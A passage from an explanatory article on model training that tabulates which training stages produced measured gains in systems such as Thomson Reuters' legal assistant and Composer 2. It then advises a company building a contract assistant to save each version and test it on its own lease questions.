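| Factuality up from 0.624 to 0.803 | Tests before and after training, on 45 questions | Reinforcement learning |
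| Thomson's gain in contract review | Scores for each main version | Mostly the change-of-values stage |
| Raters' preference for Thomson on legal tasks | Blind comparison of whole systems | Model, tools and instructions together |
| Composer 2's higher average and best scores | Repeated tests during reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning |
| Composer 2's 25-point gain on CursorBench | Comparison of the first and final models | All stages together |
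| More edits kept in Composer 1.5 | Measurements from real use | Training on live feedback |

The company with the contract assistant can't afford most of these stages, but it can copy the record-keeping. If it saves the model after each stage and runs the same tests on every version, including the original, it will know which stages helped and which did damage. Thomson Reuters' 18 general tests did not detect the damage to legal research, so the company's own tests should include questions about its leases that cover the whole task, from the first search to the cited answer.
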